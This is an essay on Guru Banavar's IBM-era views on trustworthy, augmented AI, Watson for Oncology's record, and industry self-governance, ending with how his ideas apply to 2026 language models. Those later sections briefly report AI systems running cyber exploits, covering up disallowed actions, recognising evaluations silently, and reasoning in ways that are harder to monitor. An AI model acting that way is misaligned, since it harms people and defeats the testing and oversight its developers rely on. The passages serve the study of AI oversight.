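# Guru Banavar on trustworthy AI: IBM's Watson years, 2015 to 2017

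## Who is Guru Banavar, and what did he mean by "augmented intelligence"?

Guruduth (Guru) Banavar is a computer scientist who led IBM's research on Watson, the company's family of AI systems, until April 2017. In his last two years there, he often spoke for IBM on the ethics of AI. He argued that people must be able to trust an AI system before they can benefit from it. He also argued that engineers should build such systems to extend human intelligence rather than replace it, an idea he and IBM called "augmented intelligence".

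### Working life

Banavar grew up in India, earned a doctorate in computer science in the United States and joined IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in New York in 1995, according to his speaker biography for *The IET/BCS Turing Lecture 2017* (2017). He worked there for about ten years on programming languages and distributed systems (software that runs across many machines), then returned to India to run IBM's research labs. Business Today (2008) quoted him as their director that October. In 2009 his team won a National Innovation Award from India's president for the Spoken Web, a project to widen access to technology.

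He then became chief technology officer for IBM's public-sector business, where he worked on Smarter Cities, a programme of data systems for city governments. He told Ekonomija i Biznis (2016) that Rio de Janeiro used one of these, an operations centre, to manage the daily work of more than 30 departments, including transport, energy and public safety. He later returned to the research division, where he led Watson research and ended as vice president and chief science officer for cognitive computing. On the podcast Impact AI he said the Watson job began in the late 2000s or early 2010s. But 2013 or later seems likelier, because he held a different research post, vice president of Industry Solutions, at some point after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in October 2012, according to AS/COA's *Dr. Guruduth Banavar*.

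He left IBM in April 2017, according to Stony Brook University's *Guruduth Banavar, PhD*, and became founding chief technology officer of Viome. The company measures gene activity in samples that customers send from home and sells them food advice and supplements. On the podcast he said he "jumped ship" because he had fallen in love with computational biology and wanted to work on chronic disease. He did not mention any quarrel over Watson. That interview dates from about 2023 or 2024, judging by his count of Viome's years. He came fairly close to his old subject in it when he warned that people try to sell every fashionable technology as the solution to everything, and said he wanted machine learning results that Viome's clinical staff could interpret. His conversation in The Pulse of AI's *Revolutionizing Health with AI and Bioinformatics* (2025) was also about health. He seems to have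 made no public statement on the wider risks of AI since leaving IBM.

### Watson and cognitive computing

Watson began as a machine for answering questions and became famous in 2011, when it beat two champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Banavar explained how it worked in an interview with Martin Cooper for BCS, the British Computer Society. The system holds a large and growing body of text. When a question comes in, many algorithms search that text for possible answers until a time limit runs out. Watson then scores each candidate by how sound the inference looks and how credible its sources are, and produces a set of answers, each with a confidence level. It can give only the top answer, but IBM wanted professionals to read the leading answers and choose one themselves.

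By 2017 Watson had grown from one machine into a set of software components in the cloud, Justin Richards of BCS reported from Banavar's lecture. Other companies could use them to build applications with IBM's data or their own. IBM called such systems cognitive computing. Banavar contrasted them with the tabulating machines of the early twentieth century and the programmable computers that followed, which apply rules a person has written. A cognitive system learns from data, mostly text, images and video that nobody has arranged in tables. Banavar also called the same period "the age of machine learning", so IBM's label was partly branding.

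He did insist on distinguishing specialised AI from general AI. Artificial general intelligence would do more or less everything that people do, and he told his audience that a machine would have to go through the whole educational system, as a person does, to reach that level. Specialised or "narrow" AI handles defined tasks in one field. Banavar preferred to pick an important task and deploy narrow AI at once rather than wait years for general AI.

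### The argument for augmentation

He gave his reasons most fully in a 2015 interview with the NPR reporter Alina Selyukh, *What Machines Can Learn From People And We Can Learn From Them*. At the time he was helping to design a successor to the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who converses with it cannot tell it from a person. Banavar thought imitation was the wrong target and "very limiting". Selyukh suggested that a machine has to match people before it can complement them, and he partly agreed. People and machines share basic logic and arithmetic, he said, but a lot of useful work is entirely beyond human ability. For example, nobody will ever watch all the video from the streets of New York, but a system that did might notice unusual traffic at one intersection. IBM called such unexamined material "dark data".

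He then described a division of labour in which machines find patterns in quantities of data that no person could read, while people contribute value judgments, common sense and new artistic expression. He repeated this division in the 2017 Turing Lecture, an annual event run by BCS and the Institution of Engineering and Technology. He gave the lecture in London, Cardiff, Dublin and Belfast between 20 and 23 February. He opened with the trailer for a horror film, *Morgan*, for which Watson had picked out scenes. According to Silicon Republic, he told the Dublin audience that the trailer "still needed humans, people to finish it", and that he expected AI to "work with humans, rather than as humans". In Dublin he also listed self-directed goals as a human strength.

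Banavar told Selyukh that a person has to give a cognitive system its goal, but that the system can then work toward it without supervision. In 2017 he told Cooper, "These systems aren't autonomous." The two remarks are consistent if he meant that a person decides what the system is for, the system runs by itself, and a professional then decides what to do with the output.

Selyukh then asked who would be responsible if a computer misdiagnosed a patient. Banavar said the physician would be, because a cognitive system only supports the decision, and the doctor weighs things that aren't in any database, such as the patient's social and cultural circumstances. He added that regulation requires a doctor at the point of decision, and he expected that to continue.

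The claim that machines are better at patterns and people at judgment is empirical, and advances in AI could make it false. Having people set the goals is a design decision, and the doctor's responsibility for the treatment is a matter of law. These points don't establish the conclusion in the lecture's abstract, where Banavar promised that cognitive systems and people would perform complex tasks "better than either humans or machines can do by themselves". A person and a machine together can also do worse than the better of the two alone, if the person accepts bad advice or rejects good advice. Whether they do has to be tested for each task, and IBM's most prominent test was in cancer care.

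### Watson for Oncology

Hospital staff entered a patient's details, clicked "Ask Watson" and got a list of treatments, with recommended ones in green, alternatives in orange and those to avoid in red. IBM charged between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products a hospital bought. One of its sales representatives talked of finding "even new approaches" to cancer care in large amounts of data. In a HuffPost essay of February 2017, Banavar named helping oncologists identify personalised treatments as one of Watson's "serious efforts" in health.

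That same month, The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017) reported that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had spent $62.1 million on its own Watson-based adviser and abandoned it. The article came out three days before Banavar began his Turing Lecture tour. The auditors faulted the hospital's procurement. Lynda Chin, the project's leader, described the technical problems to the medical news site STAT for a September 2017 investigation, republished as Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. She said Watson had trouble with the abbreviations, errors and shorthand in medical records, and that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few for finding useful patterns. IBM replied that Chin's project was separate from Watson for Oncology.

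STAT's reporters found that Watson for Oncology's recommendations came from the preferences of a couple of dozen physicians at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, rather than from patterns in data. These physicians had taught the system which treatments they preferred for which patients. The system searched the literature only for studies to attach to a recommendation, and its training did not draw on whether earlier patients had lived or died. In Banavar's account, the machine was supposed to contribute what people could not see for themselves, but Watson for Oncology mostly did not do this.

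Hospitals studied the system mainly by measuring concordance, the share of cases in which Watson's advice matched their own specialists' choice. The results varied widely. Oncologists at a Copenhagen hospital agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases and dropped the project. An Indian tumour board agreed in 96.4% of lung cancers and 81.0% of colon cancers, according to the literature review in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*. Agreement on a Thai hospital's past cases ranged from 56% for cervical cancer to 94% for rectal cancer. For colorectal cancer, a Shanghai team reported 91% agreement over 250 patients in *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, while *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* reported 66.9% over 175.

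The definition of a match is generous. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted agreement if Watson rated the team's choice either "Recommended" or "For consideration". Among the 175 colorectal patients, Watson rated the team's treatment "Recommended" in only 44.0% of cases and "not recommended" in 20.0%. Agreement in that group also fell as the disease advanced, from 21 of 24 patients at stage I to 8 of 17 at stage IV, though the Shanghai team found no such decline.

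I would not put much weight on any of these rates.

The rate of agreement between Watson and the specialists does not show who was right when they differed, and the specialists learned nothing new when they agreed. Some disagreements had nothing to do with medicine. In South Korea, for example, national insurance did not cover the breast cancer treatment that Watson recommended most often. Showing that Watson augments doctors' intelligence requires evidence that they treat patients better with it than without it. As of September 2017, IBM had completed no such study, and all but one of the existing studies came from paying customers or had IBM staff among their authors. IBM staff also co-wrote later studies, such as *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021).

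Some doctors found the system useful. At Manipal Hospitals in India, S.P. Somashekhar valued its speed because his 20-doctor tumour board had time to discuss only one case in six. Uhn Lee, who ran the Watson programme at a South Korean hospital, said that junior doctors could now challenge their seniors with survival figures on the screen. These are personal accounts rather than measured results, but they describe augmentation in Banavar's sense.

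In July 2018, STAT obtained slides that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, had presented a year earlier. They contained examples of "unsafe and incorrect" treatment advice, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). For a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, Watson had recommended a drug whose label warns against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained the system on invented cases. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the bad advice arose in testing and never reached real patients, and that invented cases reflect changing standards of care better than old records do. Healthcare Dive noted that STAT reported no deaths from the advice.

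Having a doctor in charge was enough protection in Copenhagen, where specialists saw that Watson's advice did not suit their patients and stopped using it. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, Watson suggested the same chemotherapy that oncologists had already picked for a 73-year-old with lung cancer. But both groups of doctors could have managed without the software. A hospital in Mongolia's capital had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson nearly 100% of the time. They kept the legal responsibility but had little basis for refusing a recommendation. The programme's manager believed their patients were still better off than with untrained generalists working alone. The manager may have been right, but nobody published outcomes that would settle the question.

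Expertise was not always enough either. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, sometimes saw Watson recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, but attach a study of patients whose cancer had. Kang could reject the advice but could not find out the reason for it. Some users also misunderstood where the advice came from. A medical director at Jupiter told patients it was like a "worldwide consultation", when it was in effect the opinion of one New York hospital.

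IBM based its reply on the same principle as Banavar. Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* (2018) quotes John Kelly, the senior vice president over IBM Research, who wrote that the company had always believed technology's role was "to assist a doctor". He said that peer-reviewed research and users' feedback had repeatedly shown better decisions, and that IBM's three cancer tools together had reached 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals and health organisations. IBM also pointed to 11 software releases in a year. Norden had earlier told STAT that no computing system was ready for cancer care without "a measure of expert human oversight". The need for expertise matters because IBM's product had the most influence in the hospital that had no experts.

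The business did not recover. By August 2018, more than a dozen partners and clients had halted or cut back their Watson cancer projects, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised by WRAL TechWire. Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, stepped down that autumn. The division ended in 2022, according to the trade blog Telecare Aware.

### A limit of the technology or a choice of product?

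Banavar presented augmentation partly as a fact about people and machines and partly as IBM's plan for making money. When Selyukh asked whether it was implausible for AI to achieve intuition or empathy, he declined to call it implausible, because many things once thought implausible no longer were. He focused instead on IBM's "design point", which was to do what people cannot easily do, "because that's where we think the business value is".

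This was candid, but it leaves the argument open to an objection. If augmentation is a design point, the technology doesn't require anyone to follow it, and a company that sees more value in taking over the professional's work can build for that instead. The AI agents of 2026 are the obvious example. A person gives an agent a broad goal, such as finding and repairing the faults in a large program, and the agent works on it for hours. It breaks the goal into smaller ones, chooses its tools and acts on the results, often while nobody is watching.

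Half of this matches what Banavar described in 2015, when he allowed for unsupervised work towards a goal that a person had set. His examples, though, were narrow. Software that ranks treatments for one patient leaves the value judgments to a doctor at the end. An agent with a broad goal has to make many of these judgments as it works, such as which side effects are acceptable and when to stop and ask, and it may have acted on them before anyone reviews the work. A defender could answer that Banavar was talking about licensed professions, where the law still requires a person to make the decision. That is fair, but the protection then comes from both the law and that person's ability to judge the advice, and a doctor without cancer training lacked that ability.

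## What did he say would make an AI system worth trusting?

The surgeon Taewoo Kang could reject Watson for Oncology's recommendations but could not trace them to a reason. Banavar had already proposed a remedy in *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems*, a white paper that IBM published in September 2016. As part of a larger plan for earning people's trust, he recommended that every AI system include a companion system to explain its behaviour. He wrote that "we trust things that behave as we expect them to." People have learned from experience that a cash machine will record their deposit and that a car will stop when they press the brake. He expected them to come to trust AI in the same way, provided that companies also followed good practices, such as obeying existing law, protecting privacy and building values into AI systems.

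### Intent, explanation and robustness

Some of the practices apply before anyone writes code. Under the heading "Intent", Banavar wanted a company to define what a system is for and make sure the purpose is ethically acceptable. An ethics adviser would assess the product as part of ordinary product management, though he did not say whether the adviser could stop a product. Developers would then test it in the field for ethical problems before releasing it widely, and users would have a permanent channel for reporting them afterwards. He also told the industry to look at the track record of its buyers, including governments.

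Banavar used the term "algorithmic responsibility" for a system's duty to explain to people how it interpreted its input and why it recommended a particular output. If a bank's software advised against a loan, for example, a companion system would show which figures the software had used, the path it had taken to the decision and the risks of that path. Banavar pointed out that health care, finance and law already had auditing software of this kind. Regulations such as HIPAA (the American rules on medical privacy) and Basel III (international standards for banks) determined what that software had to cover.

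One of his main reasons for wanting explanations was bias, which can enter through the training data or the algorithms that process it. He believed companies could manage bias, and that AI could even remove many biases from human decisions. He also wanted protection against faulty inputs, from missing data to deliberate attacks, and thought a cautious system might be worth more than "highly confident but unreliable decision support".

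"Robustness" covered testing, which he divided into verification and validation. Verification confirms that a system does the job its designers gave it, and validation confirms that it does not also do something unwanted. A program that calculates drug doses would pass verification if the doses were right, but would fail validation if it also showed one patient's record to another. Banavar saw that nobody can list the unwanted behaviours without first deciding what is good or bad in the situation, so validation depends on values. He also expected some unplanned behaviour to emerge, for instance when a system combines data from sources that used to be separate, so he wanted the checks to continue, with people overseeing them.

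### The ethics module

Banavar argued that a machine's values matter even when a person makes the final decision, because people and machines with conflicting values work badly together. But he admitted it was "not yet clear what values machines should use". Researchers were still considering several ethical theories. Deontic theories judge an act by duties, consequentialist theories by its results, and virtue ethics by what a person of good character would do.

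He was more definite about methods. In the "top-down" approach, developers write the values as rigid rules that the system must obey. This gives them tight control, but the rules work poorly in uncertain or changing situations, which AI systems are good at handling.

In the "bottom-up" approach, the system learns its values from what people do. Banavar's example was inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer specifies a reward and the system searches for behaviour that maximises it. The inverse method starts from the behaviour and infers a reward that would account for it. But several rewards can account for the same behaviour. A doctor who orders an extra scan may want to rule out a tumour, avoid a lawsuit or bring in money for the hospital, and the order looks the same in each case. Banavar recognised the risks of misreading behaviour and of learning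 from skewed data.

He proposed combining the two approaches in an ethics module. The module would start from a profession's written code of ethics, such as those in medicine and finance, and adjust the code's principles by observing how people in the profession work. Developers would build it as an API, a standard interface through which one program uses another, and adapt it to each profession. He expected every AI system to need one eventually.

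The proposal leaves open what happens when a rule conflicts with actual practice. Suppose a hospital's module requires doctors to explain the risks of a procedure before the patient consents, but the system observes tired doctors skipping the explanation on most nights. The rule will weaken if observation can change it, but otherwise the system is back to rigid rules. Banavar wrote that the module should reflect "best practices", which would exclude what the tired doctors do. But someone would still have to decide which practices are best, because that can't be determined by observation. Developers could fix a few rules permanently and let the others adjust, though he did not discuss this.

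### The Harvard Business Review essay

Banavar made his case to business readers in a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* essay, *What it Will Take for Us to Trust AI*, which IBM reposted on 6 December that year. In the white paper, bias was a reason to demand explanations, but now he called tackling it "the most urgent work". He said that people can introduce bias when they select training data, and that developers can write it into the code, intentionally or not. He also wanted many systems to explain themselves through conversation instead of a report, so that a person could ask for as much detail as they needed.

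On values, Banavar sounded much more confident than he had in September. He wrote that giving a system values that suit its task, profession or culture is "not as difficult as it sounds", because ethical systems consist of rules, as algorithms do. In the white paper he had called both how to insert values and which ones to choose unsettled, so it is hard to reconcile the two texts by saying that only the choice is difficult. The comparison with algorithms also fits some ethical theories better than others. A developer can easily write down "be honest", but that rule alone doesn't settle what a system should do when a family asks a doctor to keep a diagnosis from the patient. In the essay Banavar expected systems to fill some of these gaps by observing people, though he had warned that systems could misread people this way.

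He also wrote that delaying AI "is not an option", because people suffer every day from not knowing things they could know, such as what is wrong with a patient. That harm is real, but a hospital that installs a system that gets the diagnosis wrong also does harm, and Banavar left this out of the comparison. In the white paper he had required developers to verify and validate every system before deployment, which means delaying any system that fails its tests. The two positions are compatible if he meant only that society should not put off AI as a whole. The essay does not make that distinction, and a manager in a hurry could easily read it as a reason to deploy a system before it passes.

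### Is predictable behaviour enough?

Banavar used the line about expected behaviour in both works. In the white paper he compared AI to a cash machine and a brake, while in the essay he compared trust in AI to trust in a personal relationship. A driver trusts a brake because its effect is predictable, but people often trust a friend whose actions they can't predict, because they know what the friend cares about. Predictability is enough for a brake because everyone in the car wants the same thing from it. But when a system makes decisions about people, their interests may differ from its owner's.

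A hypothetical program screens job applications and deducts points for gaps in employment. A thousand people apply from each of two groups, and 500 in each group could do the job well. People in the second group have more gaps in their records, for reasons unrelated to their ability. The program passes 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.67. In American employment practice, a ratio below the guideline of 0.8 is a sign that a selection method may be discriminatory.

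This screen is perfectly predictable, since it gives the same application the same score every time. It can also be quite accurate. It passes at least 100 people from the first group who can't do the job and rejects at least 100 from the second who can, but if it makes only those 200 mistakes, it is right about 1,800 of the 2,000 applicants, or 90%. The employer will probably trust the screen more with experience, because it sees how its new employees perform but never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

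Asking whether the screen measures what the job requires is more useful than asking whether it behaves as expected. The law takes this approach, according to Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law on job discrimination, in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). In 2021 the agency won a settlement for women whom a trucking company had turned down as drivers because of a test. Many of them had already done the work successfully, and the company had no evidence that its test was related to the job. The law allows a requirement that affects groups unequally if it is truly job-related and no less discriminatory alternative exists. A ratio of 0.67 is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the employer broke the law.

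The EEOC may soon withdraw its official guidelines on this subject. In 2026 the Justice Department accused the commission of using them to push employers towards considering race in hiring and promotion, as CBS News reported in *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*. Burrows rejects the department's reading of the law. The commission has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the decades-old guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawal would leave the Civil Rights Act in place, but employers would have less reason to calculate the ratio.

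Several parts of Banavar's framework would reveal the screen's unequal treatment of equally qualified people, even though his premise about trust would not. The bias testing he called urgent would reveal it at once if the testers compared pass rates between the groups, and so would a field test for ethical problems. Validation would reveal it only if someone had already listed such treatment as unwanted behaviour. The screen would pass verification, because it does exactly what its designers specified. The ethics adviser might approve it too, because there is nothing wrong with making a shortlist. User feedback would probably not reveal the problem, since the user is the employer and rejected applicants don't know how anyone else did.

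Explanations would be of limited help. The companion system would truthfully report that an applicant had lost points for a fourteen-month gap, but nothing would prompt it to mention the applicant's group. To see the pattern, someone would have to collect many explanations and sort them by group. The ethics module could help or do harm. A written rule on pass rates would flag the screen, but a module that learned by observing recruiters who also dislike gaps would come to allow it.

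A system can also earn people's trust without deserving it. The literature review *Trust in AI* (2024), which includes Banavar's framework, cites findings that people trust a system more when they perceive it as fair, and that accuracy increases their trust more than explainability does. An employer who sees 90% accuracy and never compares the groups would trust the invented screen as both fair and accurate.

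Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM took up this problem in *FactSheets* in 2019, two years after Banavar left. They argued that accuracy alone may be enough in some areas, but that decisions about credit, court cases and medical treatment need more. They proposed that the supplier of an AI service publish a standard document covering its purpose, performance, safety and security. They also argued that suppliers should not choose their own measures and test conditions, because they may choose flattering ones. A standard test could require the seller of the hiring screen to publish the 0.67 as well as the 90% it would naturally advertise.

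### Explaining models that leave no path to show

Banavar's companion system suits software whose steps someone can list. For example, a lending program that checks income, then debts, then payment history leaves a path that another program can display. The large language models of 2026 leave no path that people can read, because they turn text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which go through many stages of calculation before the result is turned back into text.

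Researchers at the AI company Anthropic spent years working towards a full account of those calculations, trying to divide a model into parts that people could understand and describe how the parts produce its behaviour. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team has moved over the past year towards work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering in 2025. Both teams still study what happens inside models, but a complete explanation is no longer their main goal.

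Explanation through conversation, on the other hand, is now routine. Anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer and keep asking for more detail. But the reply is more output from the same model, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the model reached the answer. Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues that this risk is unavoidable because the model computes with numbers and loses information when it translates them into language. The argument concerns what anyone can guarantee, so we can't infer from it how often explanations are wrong.

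There are signs that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The nearest thing to Banavar's companion system may be a method from Anthropic, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry real information about the activation. It does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, but they still became more informative during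 training in all three models tested. The method is useful to a specialist who can check a surprising description by other means, but Banavar had in mind the kind of explanation a doctor or loan officer needs, one that is reliable without that extra work.

### Written values and trained values

Developers later combined written principles with learning, as Banavar thought they should. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, both long documents in ordinary language about how a model should behave. In one training method, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and revises it, and developers then train the model on the revised answers.

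Banavar imagined a separate ethics module that developers could adapt for each profession. Training instead spreads the effects of the principles through the whole network, so a hospital can't take out the values and inspect them. The principles are also much more general than a professional code. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes the aim as making Claude helpful, harmless and honest, and the same model may assist a nurse and a stockbroker within the same hour. Businesses can add instructions for their own field, which is a little like his adaptable interface. But the AI companies revise the documents themselves and do not let a model rewrite them by observing its users. This avoids the problem of the tired doctors, though it gives the developer a great deal of say over the values.

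Written values have not been enough to ensure good behaviour. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. These failures count against the claim in Banavar's essay that inserting values is fairly easy, and fit much better with the doubts in his white paper.

### Testing models that can recognise a test

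Testing before release is useful only if a system behaves in the test as it will in use. This is a safe assumption for a brake or the invented hiring screen, but less safe for current language models. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which their method indicated that the model had recognised an evaluation without mentioning it, and they supported the finding with independent methods. Recognising a test does not necessarily make a model behave better, but a model that can tell a test from real use could behave differently in real use, so a good test result is weaker evidence than Banavar assumed.

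His demand for continued checks therefore matters more now than it did in 2016. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute, makes a similar case for monitoring AI agents while they work. Agents may work in critical infrastructure or financial services, where monitoring can catch a mistake or an unauthorised action in time for a person or an automatic safeguard to step in. The institute cautions that many of the techniques are new, researchers understand their limits poorly, and some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

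## Who did he think should keep AI companies responsible?

In the white paper, Banavar called compliance with ethical guidelines "a collective responsibility" shared by the companies that develop AI, the industries that use it and the agencies that regulate them. He added civil society in his February 2017 HuffPost essay. He did not say who would decide if these groups disagreed, or what should happen to a company that ignored its own guidelines.

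### Inside IBM

Banavar said IBM was setting up an internal Cognitive Ethics Board to "discuss, advise and guide" the development and deployment of AI. He said it was also creating a company-wide curriculum on ethical development and a research programme called Cognitive Ethics and Society.

Others contributed to these plans. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, joined IBM in 2015 to work on AI ethics and brought together 40 colleagues to explore the subject. According to *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (Green and Lim, 2021), this group researched and published the white paper, although only Banavar's name is on it.

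Green and Lim treat IBM's later AI Ethics Board as the one the white paper promised. If they are right, IBM took about three years to set it up. In a five-year review, IBM (2024) dates the board to 2019, two years after Banavar left, and does not mention an earlier one.

IBM describes a process in which each business unit has "focal points", employees who first review proposed uses of AI and pass some of them to the board. They consider what data went into the system, who will use it and where, and whether it could have harmful secondary uses. IBM then sets conditions for the project. All employees also receive ethics training every year.

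The present board goes further than Banavar promised in one respect, because it is meant to decide as well as advise. But it answers to a committee of IBM's most senior leaders, and the 2024 review doesn't give the number of projects the board changed or refused, or show whether it has ever cost IBM a sale. Rossi and Betsy Greytok now chair it under a new name, the Responsible Technology Board. A board with real authority would have to stop some projects, yet on IBM's website they compare governance to a car's brakes, which "aren't there to stop us" but let the company drive faster.

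### Three principles and the "misuse" cases

IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, presented three principles for AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 17 January 2017: purpose, transparency and skills (SiliconANGLE, *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty lays out guidelines for ethical AI development*, 2017). IBM said in *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era* that its AI would augment human intelligence and stay within human control. The company said it would disclose when and why it used AI in its products, the major sources of data and expertise behind them, and the methods it used to train them. It also said it would help students, workers and citizens learn the skills to work with such systems.

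In the HuffPost essay a month later, Banavar recommended the principles to "any organization" that develops AI. He changed "skills" to "opportunity" and made developers responsible for helping people take advantage of the new economy. His shorter version of the transparency principle covered a system's purpose and "all major sources of data", but not expertise or training methods. He also left out IBM's promise, mainly of interest to its customers, that clients would own their business models and intellectual property.

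He may simply have been saving space, but the omission matters. Under IBM's wording, the company would have had to tell users of Watson for Oncology that the system's advice came from doctors at one hospital. Under Banavar's, it could perhaps have listed only the journals that the system searched.

IBM changed the list again in 2018, when it published its Principles for Trust and Transparency. It made data ownership a separate principle, alongside augmentation and transparency, and dropped skills, though it still runs training programmes.

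Banavar also wrote that his team was trying to consider "misuse" cases, the ways somebody might abuse a product, as well as use cases, the ways customers are supposed to use it. In his earlier example of New York's street video, the software is meant to spot unusual traffic, but a police officer might use it to follow a former partner around the city. Developers who think of such misuse early can blur faces or record every search.

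Banavar's business reason for taking such trouble was that people have to trust a system before they adopt it, and "adoption is the only path to business success". This gives a company a motive to protect its customers, but it does less to protect the people in the video, because they don't decide whether to buy the software.

### What IBM asked of government

In 2016 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked companies and others how the country should prepare for AI. Banavar (2016) presented IBM's response to the public on 3 August in *Charting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He called governments "important partners" and said social and economic policies, education and long-range research would bring AI's benefits sooner.

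In the closing part of its response, which WRAL TechWire published, IBM asked policymakers to encourage a factual discussion of what AI can and can't do, develop "progressive social and economic policies" for deploying it, prepare future generations through education and workforce programmes, and pay for long-term research across disciplines. None of these requests would have put a new obligation on an AI company. IBM's researchers also wrote that the risks people had identified were "often overstated" and that society could manage them in any case.

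IBM went further in its response and urged policymakers to make cognitive computing, its own brand of AI, "the main thrust" of AI policy. Governments could reasonably have granted all four requests, but IBM's promotion of its own brand is a reason to be careful with its judgment of the risks. Banavar judged the risks similarly in the white paper, where he wrote that stifling AI would be a "far greater risk" than AI itself.

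He gave regulators a share of the responsibility, and neither he nor IBM opposed regulation as such. At Davos, Rometty said, "There will be regulations and rules", according to TechRepublic's *3 guiding principles for ethical AI, from IBM CEO Ginni Rometty*. IBM later asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for risky uses of AI rather than for the algorithms themselves, and for laws that hold both developers and deployers accountable. It opposed licences for developing AI. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, argued for this approach before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023.

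### The founding of the Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced a non-profit body called the Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society. It would do research, recommend best practices on matters such as fairness, privacy and reliability, and improve public understanding of AI. *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (Parloff, 2016) reported that each company would have one seat on a ten-member board and that people from universities and non-profits would fill the rest. The founders said it did not intend to lobby governments.

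Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the partnership's co-chair, promised that it would be "fiercely independent" and deliberate in public. The companies had pledged to fund it for several years but did not disclose the amount, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*.

In January 2017 Apple gained a seat on the board, and six people from outside the big companies joined it. Ravipati's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* lists the six, who included Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts and the economist Jason Furman, who had advised President Obama. Another was Dario Amodei of OpenAI, which was then a non-profit but had Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among its supporters.

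Banavar's documented role was to speak for the group. He told NPR that the companies had talked informally "for many years" and could now formalise the conversation, as WRVO's *Tech Giants Team Up To Tackle The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence* records. He expected the group to publish, perhaps sponsor research, and create a forum for education, but said that "foremost, this is a platform for open discussion across industry". Its goals were near-term, and he acknowledged that it could not stop rogue uses of AI, because its purpose was in effect advisory.

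Rossi represented IBM at the launch and took the company's seat on the board. She appears in the launch photograph in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, which Suleyman (2016) published for DeepMind. No further role for Banavar is documented, and he left IBM about seven months after the launch.

### Were the companies writing their own rules?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who joined the board that January, told NPR that some companies had already had to "make up their own best practices", and he welcomed the Partnership as an improvement. A critic could reply that the companies would still be setting their own practices, but as a group. The digital rights group Access Now made a related point even as it joined, in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*. It said ethical principles could only be a first step and that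 governments had to match them with binding safeguards.

Banavar's side had a reasonable answer. Few laws dealt specifically with AI in 2016, and the European Union did not propose its AI Act until 2021. To write rules, officials would have needed to know what good practice looked like, and the companies held much of that knowledge. The companies could start open discussion at once.

The weakness of an advisory body is that it can write rules but can't make companies follow them. Suppose testing a product for bias delays its release by two months. A company that does the tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so both might prefer a rule that everyone had to follow.

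The Partnership has produced things that people use. Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership* lists examples including a public database of AI incidents, launched in 2020, that now holds more than 1,000 reports, and a 2023 framework for labelling and handling AI-generated media. Sixteen organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, reported in 2024 on how they had adopted that framework. Google DeepMind adopted the Partnership's recommendations on hiring the workers who label training data. These are changes at named companies, though the Partnership compiled the list itself.

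Access Now resigned from the Partnership in October 2020, after about a year as a member. In its letter, it said that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" and that it had not found the Partnership influencing the companies' attitudes. It also wanted bans on some technologies, such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, and did not expect the Partnership to support them.

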